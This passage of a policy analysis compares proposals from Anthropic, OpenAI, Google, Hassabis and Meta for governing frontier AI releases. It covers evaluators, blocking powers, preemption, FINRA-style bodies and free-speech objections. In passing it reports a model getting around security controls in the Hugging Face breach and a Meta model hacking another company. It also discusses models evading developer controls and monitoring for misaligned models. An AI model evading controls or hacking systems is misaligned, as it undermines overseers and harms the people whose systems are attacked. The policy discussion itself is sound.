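Illinois's auditors mainly check compliance, but the evaluators Anthropic proposes would judge whether the developer is right about the danger, so a developer would find it much harder to avoid scrutiny by writing a weak framework. These evaluators would need far more expertise than the auditors, and Anthropic concedes that a mature field of them doesn't exist yet. Companies might also look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases, and that the industry could pay them through a common fund.

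The framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Evaluators would examine models regularly and review the latest risk report, but the framework does not require them to finish before a particular model goes on sale. A developer could release a new model in the months between two reviews, and the public would at first have only the developer's own system card.

### When the government could act

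Anthropic would have the agency seek penalties for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, and would make the penalties rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. It also wants a ban on intentionally false or materially misleading safety statements. For the power to block models, it offers lawmakers a set of options instead of one fixed scheme. An agency would review the published documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

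1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

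A developer could fix the first three violations by finishing a report, hiring a better evaluator or giving the evaluator more access. Only the last violation involves a dangerous model. The agency could respond to a violation by fining the developer or by banning it from releasing further covered models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

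Anthropic then lists ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with faster lawsuits or temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent. A temporary measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its remedies through fast judicial review.

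The ban on the agency's own risk assessments would make the evaluator very powerful. If officials thought a model was dangerous but both the developer and the evaluator disagreed, the officials could only question the evaluator's qualifications or access. That would protect a company from an official with a grudge, but it could also prevent the government from acting on what it knows. For example, a classified test might show that a model can shut down a power grid, which the evaluator missed because it had no security clearance. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, similarly says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. Anthropic's framework would let a government body eventually serve as the evaluator, which could solve this problem.

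### The draft bill

Anthropic also wrote a bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico reported this on October 16, and CNA published Reuters' account of the report as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework, but the bill's conditions for blocking a model look considerably stricter than the framework's.

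The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

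Under Anthropic's draft bill, no federal department, agency or officer other than Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Commerce couldn't act alone to shut down a model either, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These limits would probably rule out another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

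The 50-death threshold in Anthropic's proposed bill concerns the harm a model might cause, so Commerce could go to court before anyone was hurt. Truthout's headline, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, could suggest that people must die first. The distinction matters because, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes, none of the incidents that leading laboratories have disclosed caused harm on that scale. The bill's numbers also match the definition of catastrophic risk in the state laws.

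The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than the numbers. The June framework, by contrast, would let the agency act on a "significant" risk. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen may need months to make it, and the government may not know the person exists. A developer could argue that such a risk is serious but not imminent. Commerce could answer that it becomes imminent as soon as the public can use the model. Unless the bill defines the word, the judge would have to choose between these readings, perhaps while the model was still on sale.

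The bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Truthout criticises this arrangement as a conflict of interest. As in Illinois, the rule prevents a developer from paying for a particular result, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The common fund and random assignment in Anthropic's own framework would deal with this problem better.

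Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But it would apply to fewer developers because it covers only those that train models with more than 10^26 operations, Broadband Breakfast reports.

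Anthropic has also resisted one version of a blocking power. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays what unnamed sources told Punchbowl. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. If the report is accurate, Anthropic supports a government power to block models but cares a great deal about its form.

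### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on June 2, eight days before Anthropic's proposals. OpenAI agrees that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. It wants Congress to adopt the provisions that the state laws share, add a yearly independent audit of whether developers comply, and make CAISI a permanent agency with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers.

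Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and would recommend changes. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose the findings and how it had responded to them.

Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a slow agency shouldn't hold up frequent releases, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". The deadline addresses a weakness of mandatory testing, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay every new model without finding anything wrong with it.

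Publicity would be the main pressure on a developer that ignored CAISI's advice. OpenAI also wants developers to stay liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. The company would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers that want government contracts a reason to cooperate.

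OpenAI asked for more in September, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's new list included mandatory monitoring for misaligned models, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. The notice requirement would close an important gap, because the June blueprint had asked companies to report incidents involving deployed models, and the breach began in a test.

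A model normally has to pass a gate, so the September request seems to go further than an evaluation whose results a developer can ignore. But a gate can also be internal, like the one OpenAI had already introduced for its Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. OpenAI also promised to slow or stop work on systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard, but under that promise it still judges its own models.

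Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on November 10 that falls between the two companies' plans. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, as under OpenAI's blueprint.

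### Missing methods and undefined terms

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed critique of OpenAI's blueprint on June 18. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) examines what it would take to make each provision work.

Khan first objects that there are no agreed methods yet for much of what CAISI would have to measure. The blueprint gives priority to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. There is no accepted way to measure either this or loss of control, and a duty to track them can't bind anyone until there is. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measurements with the developers. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise but warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods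 and keep the final say over them.

The blueprint also leaves important terms undefined, including "severe" risk or harm, on which evaluations, liability and whistleblower protection all depend. Khan compares the duty to report critical safety incidents with a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

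She is most critical of automatically permitting release if CAISI misses the deadline, because the evaluation would then constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She estimates that the House draft of the Great American AI Act implies funding of about $100 million a year, and thinks expert staff would be harder to afford than computing power. She also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of certified private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could perhaps assess so few companies sooner, and the companies wouldn't be paying their own assessors.

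Some of this is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI proposed principles and expected lawmakers and technical experts to work out the details. It would also make the evaluation mandatory only after CAISI was ready. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, agreed that implementation details matter a lot but thought the document far exceeded expectations. Khan considers it legitimate not to want a single government censor deciding whether a company can release a model. But she thinks losing the only firm means of stopping a dangerous model does reduce safety, because disclosure and liability can't undo a catastrophe.

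Her points about methods also apply to Anthropic's plan, perhaps with more force. An evaluator's finding of "significant" risk could lead to a ban, so a vague term or an unreliable test would do more damage than in a scheme that only produces recommendations. Developers would have just six months after enactment to start working with evaluators, though Anthropic admits that the evaluation field is immature. It does suggest that lawmakers could begin with lighter enforcement and strengthen it as evaluators improve.

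### Which state laws would survive

Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would turn the common parts of the state laws into the national standard. Lehane's July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists these parts as a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He wants other states to keep to these and leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

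OpenAI proposes that Congress preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it would have Congress displace state law only for particular functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and have courts resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states.

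The difference would matter if, for example, New York required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. OpenAI's version would probably displace that rule because it addresses loss of control, which is one of OpenAI's frontier safety risks. Anthropic's version would probably leave the rule in place unless Congress had expressly taken over that function too, because the rule doesn't concern testing, licensing or reporting.

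Khan worries most that preemption could free developers from state rules before the federal ones work. Congress can cancel state laws in a single vote, while CAISI may need years to develop its methods. The blueprint has preemption follow the federal framework, but a framework could count as "in place" when Congress passes it or only when CAISI can carry out the evaluations. A law could prevent a gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is operating.

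Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its June framework would let Congress take over similar functions, so the scope of the preemption is fairly consistent with its earlier position. It is more doubtful that the bill is strong enough to justify preemption by Anthropic's own test, given the requirement of imminent risk. Incident reporting could also become slower, because New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadlines if Congress overrode the state rules and adopted the framework's 15-day deadline.

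### One dangerous model under both plans

Suppose a developer with $2 billion a year in AI revenue trains a model using 3 x 10^25 FLOP. An outside evaluator finds that the model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around the model's filters. The developer thinks the evaluator is exaggerating and wants to release the model.

Anthropic's framework covers the developer because training the model took three times the threshold of 10^25 computing operations and the developer's revenue is well above $500 million. The evaluator would publish its disagreement in its review. Releasing the model with the same filters, despite the finding of significant risk, would be the fourth violation on the agency's list. The agency could then seek a fine and a ban on the developer's next models, and could try to restrict this one as an extreme case. If Congress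 had chosen the version with court enforcement, the agency would have to sue, but it might get a temporary order while the case was pending.

The draft bill would make it harder to suspend the model, even if it kept the framework's computing threshold. The evaluator would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours only if it concluded that the risk was imminent. Commerce would then have to persuade the judge in Washington, D.C. The developer would point out that the virus would take months to make and that nobody was known to be making it. The judge might still suspend the model, but the evaluator's finding of a serious biological risk would no longer be enough.

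OpenAI's blueprint might not cover the model. The state laws that OpenAI wants Congress to build on start at 10^26 operations of training compute, and this model used 30% of that. If Congress copied the threshold, the developer would have no federal duty to submit the model to CAISI, however dangerous it was. But OpenAI doesn't specify a numerical threshold for the CAISI evaluation, so Congress could set a lower one or base it on capabilities.

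Suppose it did, and gave CAISI 60 days. If CAISI confirmed the danger on day 50 and recommended better filters, the developer could release the model unchanged the next day. The developer would have to disclose the finding and how it responded, which could drive away customers and help victims in a later lawsuit. If CAISI had too few biologists and missed the deadline, the developer could release the model on day 61 with no government finding to disclose. The proposed federal purchasing rule would keep government agencies from using the model, because CAISI had not evaluated it. As worded, the same rule wouldn't stop them from using it if CAISI had finished on time and found it dangerous.

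## The case against a government power to block releases

Anthropic would let the government keep that model off the market. Google would rather have developers certify their own models to an industry body under federal supervision. Meta opposes almost any fixed delay before a release, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a president could use power over AI models to punish speech. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the leaders of the main laboratories agree that the most capable models need some oversight but disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say.

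### Google's industry regulator

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, a federal agency such as the Commerce Department would supervise it, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google cites several existing bodies as models, including state bar associations and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. These bodies write and enforce binding rules for their members, but a government authority can overrule them.

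The best argument for FARO is that it could pay market salaries and its employees could hold the security clearances needed to see classified information. CAISI may struggle to afford such experts, and many private evaluators lack the clearances. As a specialised body, FARO could also revise its technical standards faster than Congress could revise a statute.

Developers would join once they had built a frontier model. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but wants to quickly replace it with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That test would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to build, which Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds could miss.

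Before releasing a "materially new frontier model", a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google also wants FARO to verify developers' practices before a launch, but doesn't describe an approval step or say what would happen if FARO were dissatisfied.

The yearly outside audits Google proposes would at first cover procedures, but once FARO had technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves. Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, so Google seems to envision a gradual move from voluntary to mandatory audits.

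The companies would get three protections. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which limits the risk of leaking trade secrets. A company could respond to the findings and submit a plan to fix any problems before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

Each protection has a drawback. Suppose a developer skips a biological test that its framework requires, attests in February that it followed the framework, and releases the model. The auditor arrives in December, after customers have used the model for ten months. If the predefined documents don't include the test records, the auditor may never notice the omission. If they do, the company can promise to run the test next time, and only FARO learns what happened. Illinois will at least require the company to publish a redacted audit report.

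FARO's standards would also cover only some dangers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by separating frontier AI from everyday AI, Google helps decide which harms get special attention. There are good reasons to separate them, since a chatbot that upsets a teenager and a model that helps design a pathogen call for different experts. But even among severe dangers, Google's test for membership leaves out loss of control, and the Hugging Face breach happened the month after Google published its plan.

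### Hassabis would eventually make the test compulsory

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which also proposes a body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it, and that commercial and geopolitical competition keeps developers from taking the time they need.

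Developers would at first share their models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and also for deception or attempts to get around safeguards, a risk that Google's membership test omits. It would design its first tests with the developers, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

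Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis therefore accepts blocking, but he wants a technical body to do it against a published standard after a trial period, instead of giving officials the power at the start. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and said other lab leaders agreed with the general idea. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) said support for the idea was building. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August but is still chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of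 AI technology* (2026).

### How FINRA works, and where AI differs

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its member firms. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

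The SEC supervises FINRA extensively. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which usually publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules and inspects its work. Federal law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes a rule can't leave and keep doing the same business.

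FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand their records. If they find misconduct, FINRA can bring a disciplinary case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. So a private body can have a great deal of power, but the government has to be able to check it.

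An AI regulator would find it harder than FINRA to stay independent, because FINRA has thousands of member firms and the United States has only about five frontier developers. If they split the budget equally, one angry member could threaten about a fifth of the regulator's income. A compulsory fee set by law would reduce this problem. The same few companies would also supply most of the regulator's industry directors and many of its experts.

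Examiners can also usually check whether a broker traded without permission or charged a hidden fee, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to evade human control. A cheated investor can often get money back, but fining an AI developer can't undo a pandemic its model helped cause. An AI regulator would therefore need to be right before the release, and FINRA's methods work best after the fact.

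### Three companies plan to start without the government

The supervised version stalled in Washington. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that in an August call with Trump, Zuckerberg raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator. By early September, the remaining options were a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the American film industry's.

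Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then made their own plan. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), had apparently not launched by early December.

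The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still unsettled. The companies had first wanted federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards themselves before the government took a larger role. SAFA therefore looks more like a substitute for a supervised body than proof that all three companies prefer to work unsupervised.

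The founders hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted SAFA to add more, which left the division of work between the two bodies unclear. They had also discussed possible leaders, including former White House officials from both parties, but hadn't approached all of them.

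| | Government supervision | Membership | Check before release | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | Compulsory for nearly all firms serving the public | Approves firms and licenses professionals | Fine, suspension, expulsion or bar |
| Google's FARO | A federal agency | Developers of frontier models | Developer attests, and FARO verifies its practices | Unspecified |
| Hassabis's body | Federal oversight | Voluntary at first | Tests for up to 30 days | Eventually, no release in the US |
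| SAFA | None planned | Undecided | Standards for outside tests, perhaps its own tests | Undecided |

SAFA would resemble FINRA least, because no regulator would supervise it and no law would require companies to join. A company that disliked a finding could resign. SAFA would also have trouble coordinating the kind of slowdown Hassabis has in mind, since competitors that agree to hold back products risk an antitrust case, and no federal regulator would have approved the agreement.

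Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes the main objection to relying on certification. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she says outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone has to set measurement standards, tell the right people when a model fails, and make the company fix the fault. She points out that the limits of outside assessment have repeatedly shown in finance and aviation, the industries AI companies like to cite.

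Google can reply that FARO would have a federal supervisor and could add harder requirements as its methods improved. Hassabis has a stronger answer, because under his plan a failed test would eventually keep a model off the American market. But relying on that answer means giving up most of the case against a blocking power. A developer may still reasonably prefer to be blocked by engineers applying a technical standard than by a letter from a cabinet secretary, but that preference doesn't justify leaving the final decision with the developer.

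### Zuckerberg's case against delay

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10, Zuckerberg argues that AI is perhaps the most competitive industry in history and that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is extremely valuable. He says a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models overtake them. He thinks falling behind China would probably do more lasting harm to national security than any specific problem that arises during AI's development.

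This argument rests on a concern about concentrated power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg similarly argues that one person with an extraordinary AI hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people could find and fix flaws in their own systems. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. He considers a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself more dangerous than one that releases it.

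He would still involve the government. Developers would give it intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and provide engineers to help use them. Officials could use a checkpoint to search power grids and banking systems for flaws and repair them before the finished model reached the public. This work would happen during training, so it wouldn't require a separate waiting period at the end.

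Giving officials an early copy of a model is useful for cyber defence. Officials who wanted to restrict Fable 5 until they had strengthened their own systems might have needed less time if they had received one. But a checkpoint may not show everything the finished model can do, because the last stages of training can add abilities or weaken safeguards. And if officials found a danger they couldn't patch, Zuckerberg's plan would give them no way to hold the model back.

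A month's delay also does less harm than it might seem. Suppose an American developer finishes a model every four months and has a two-month lead over a Chinese rival. A one-month review would move its releases from months 0, 4 and 8 to months 1, 5 and 9. Its lead in products that customers can use would fall from two months to one, which is a serious commercial loss. But the delay wouldn't grow with each model as long as the developer kept training the next one during the review. The developer could also use the finished model internally during that month, so its lead in research might hardly change. Foreign laboratories would also have to wait longer before they could copy the model by training on its answers.

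Meta could answer that sales pay for the next model and that customers reveal faults that testers miss, so delaying one release would also delay the next model somewhat. That is plausible, but a one-month delay would probably have little effect on such rich companies. A slow agency that kept extending its reviews would be a bigger problem. Zuckerberg concedes that when American companies lead by more than a few months, taking more time to reduce risks may be safer. He mainly objects to a fixed timetable for every model, and a law could address that by giving the reviewer a short deadline and letting most models through early.

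The balance-of-power argument is weakest on biology, because protecting people from a new virus takes much longer than patching software, which a company can do within days of learning about a flaw. Giving everyone the same biological tools would help vaccine researchers, but an attacker could release a virus long before a vaccine was ready. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that scientists should speed up the search for cures. He would adjust if harmful examples emerged, but the first could be a pandemic that kills millions of people.

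### A board that can say no

Zuckerberg agrees that he shouldn't be the only person who decides whether to release a superintelligent model. Meta is giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He encourages other companies to do the same, because their chief executives also have a lot of authority over releases.

The board could use this power to stop a model faster than a court or agency could, and with full access to the company's information. It might also take a broader view than managers who have promised a launch date. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors. The directors' main duty is to the company and its shareholders, while most victims of a catastrophe would be neither shareholders nor customers. As Pielemeier and colleagues note, the essay doesn't mention external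 audits, so the public would have to trust the directors' judgement.

Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, sympathises with Zuckerberg's goals but doubts that Meta will follow through. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, then dropped the votes. It also created an Oversight Board to review decisions about what people could post, which Frazier thinks has largely fallen short of expectations. Critics had another reason to doubt Meta. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company.

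Meta can fairly reply that an imperfect board is better than a chief executive acting alone. Zuckerberg also suggests that an industry-wide version of the process would help. This seems inconsistent with the position that ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) attributes to him, that each company should take responsibility for its own products and the industry shouldn't coordinate its safety standards.

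### Open-weight models and Cohere

On the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released the weights of a small model family called Muse Glimmer and promised to do the same later for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argues that open weights spread power, make software safer because more people can find flaws, and give the world an American alternative to Chinese models. He notes that Hugging Face and other companies have used open models to help patch their systems after security incidents.

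A release review could burden developers that publish model weights more than others. A company that sells access to a closed model can agree to add a filter, monitor users or serve only approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A developer that publishes weights can't make those promises, because users can run the model on their own computers and remove the filter. If the standard assumes that a developer controls its model after release, an open-weight model may fail even if it is no more capable than a closed one that passes.

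李 reports that some people also fear SAFA could shut competitors, particularly open-source developers, out of the process. The founders didn't expect Meta and many open-source developers to face evaluation in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later, once their models were capable enough. They would then have to meet rules that three closed-model companies had written. Pielemeier and colleagues also list Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, among the competitors pushing back against the large developers' calls for regulation. In a blog post, Cohere asks who gets to define the rules for AI, which its larger rivals would probably write.

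The main objection is that open weights make a check before release more important. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, neither the developer nor the government can recall them, so a mistaken release usually can't be reversed.

Open-weight developers can reply that a reviewer should count only the added danger from a release, and that blocking an American model protects nobody if a Chinese model with the same abilities is already free to download. This argument is good for models behind the frontier but poor for a model with new abilities. Hassabis's plan partly reflects this difference, because it would exempt all models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, adds that Meta has commercial reasons for its position, because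 its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and openness could help it stand out.

### Could blocking a model violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction. The Cato Institute argues that people express themselves when they develop and use AI, so giving the government power over models also gives it power over expression. For example, a chatbot's answers about immigration or abortion reflect its developer's choices, and users rely on chatbots to write articles and speeches.

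Cato objects that the executive can currently restrict a model without fixed criteria, published reasons or an appeals process. A president who disliked a model's politics could claim that it was dangerous, and the public would have no way to check. The company might change the model's answers to avoid trouble. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. Cato also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", who said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate. Cooperating could mean fixing a dangerous flaw or changing answers that officials dislike.

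Supporters of a blocking power can point out that Fable 5 lost its licence-free status because of its ability to hack, and that a rule about what software does differs from a rule about the opinions it expresses. Courts usually give the government more leeway when a restriction is unrelated to the message. Cato also overstates the problem when it says a company cannot go to court. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, but a company can still bring a constitutional claim, and a lawsuit over the Fable directive had begun before the government withdrew the directive.

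Cato can reply that without published reasons, nobody can tell whether officials acted because of the hacking or the opinions. This is its best point, but a statute could largely address it. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the censor to go to court and carry the burden of proof, limited any restraint before the ruling to a short fixed period, and demanded a prompt judicial decision. If judges treated models like films, which they might not, Anthropic's draft bill would be fairly safe from a legal challenge because it requires a court order. A law that forced developers to carry out an agency's recommendations before release, without a judge, would be easier to challenge.

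Cato accepts that guardrails against AI risks are important. Its argument is strong against the power the government used in June, but much weaker against a narrow power, controlled by a court, to block models that pose one of a few named dangers.

### Can the state make a company publish?

The First Amendment can also protect people from having to speak, so companies can use it to challenge disclosure laws. The government can usually require a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its products, such as the ingredients of a food, but it has a harder time requiring opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

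xAI brought the best-known AI case in December 2025, when it sued over California's AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI argued that the law compels speech and forces it to give away trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from its choice of data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The law was still in place in June, when the draft Great American AI Act proposed to override it.

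California can answer that the sources of training data are facts, and that customers and copyright holders have good reasons to want to know them. The trade-secret complaint is more serious, because a summary detailed enough to help a copyright holder may also help a competitor.

SB 53 is easier to defend on trade secrets because it lets companies redact them. Whether it compels opinions is less clear. Whether an outside evaluator tested a model is a fact, but a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a judgement, and a developer could argue that the state is making it take a position on a disputed scientific question. The state could reply that SB 53 doesn't tell the developer what to conclude. A company that considers its model safe can say so, as long as the statement isn't materially false or misleading.

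## The case for stronger public control

Google, Meta and the Cato Institute fear government power over model releases for different reasons. Many other critics are more worried about leaving release decisions to the companies, but they disagree about who should make them instead. Consumer groups, former AI lab staff and some legislators want a public regulator, independent of the industry, to enforce binding standards. Some national security officials and commentators want the executive branch to decide case by case and keep much of the evidence secret.

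### Why the developer shouldn't decide

The argument for a regulator starts with the fact that a developer earns money by releasing a model, while the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be strangers. Lawsuits can correct this only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should expect a net loss unless users gain more than $8 billion from the release. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would still expect to profit from the release, even if a court would take everything it owns after a pandemic.

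Nobody can estimate such numbers well, and developers also care about their reputations and their staff. The example shows only that a company can act rationally, obey the law and still take a risk that the public would refuse.

A company can also withdraw its own rules, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to reduce risks regardless of what its rivals did. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* cites a report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August, although OpenAI says other teams took over the work. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the nonprofit AI Now, says self-regulation has "consistently" failed. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests are a counterexample, since they came partly from its own policy, but nobody outside the company could have made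 it keep them.

Presidents can withdraw rules too. Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. So this part of the argument supports government control by statute specifically.

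### The comparison with medicines

Advocates of a regulator often point out that drug companies don't approve their own drugs. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that they must run clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) established. The manufacturer pays for the trials and produces most of the evidence, but FDA staff examine the data. The company can't sell the drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective enough for a stated use, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful to keep it off the market.

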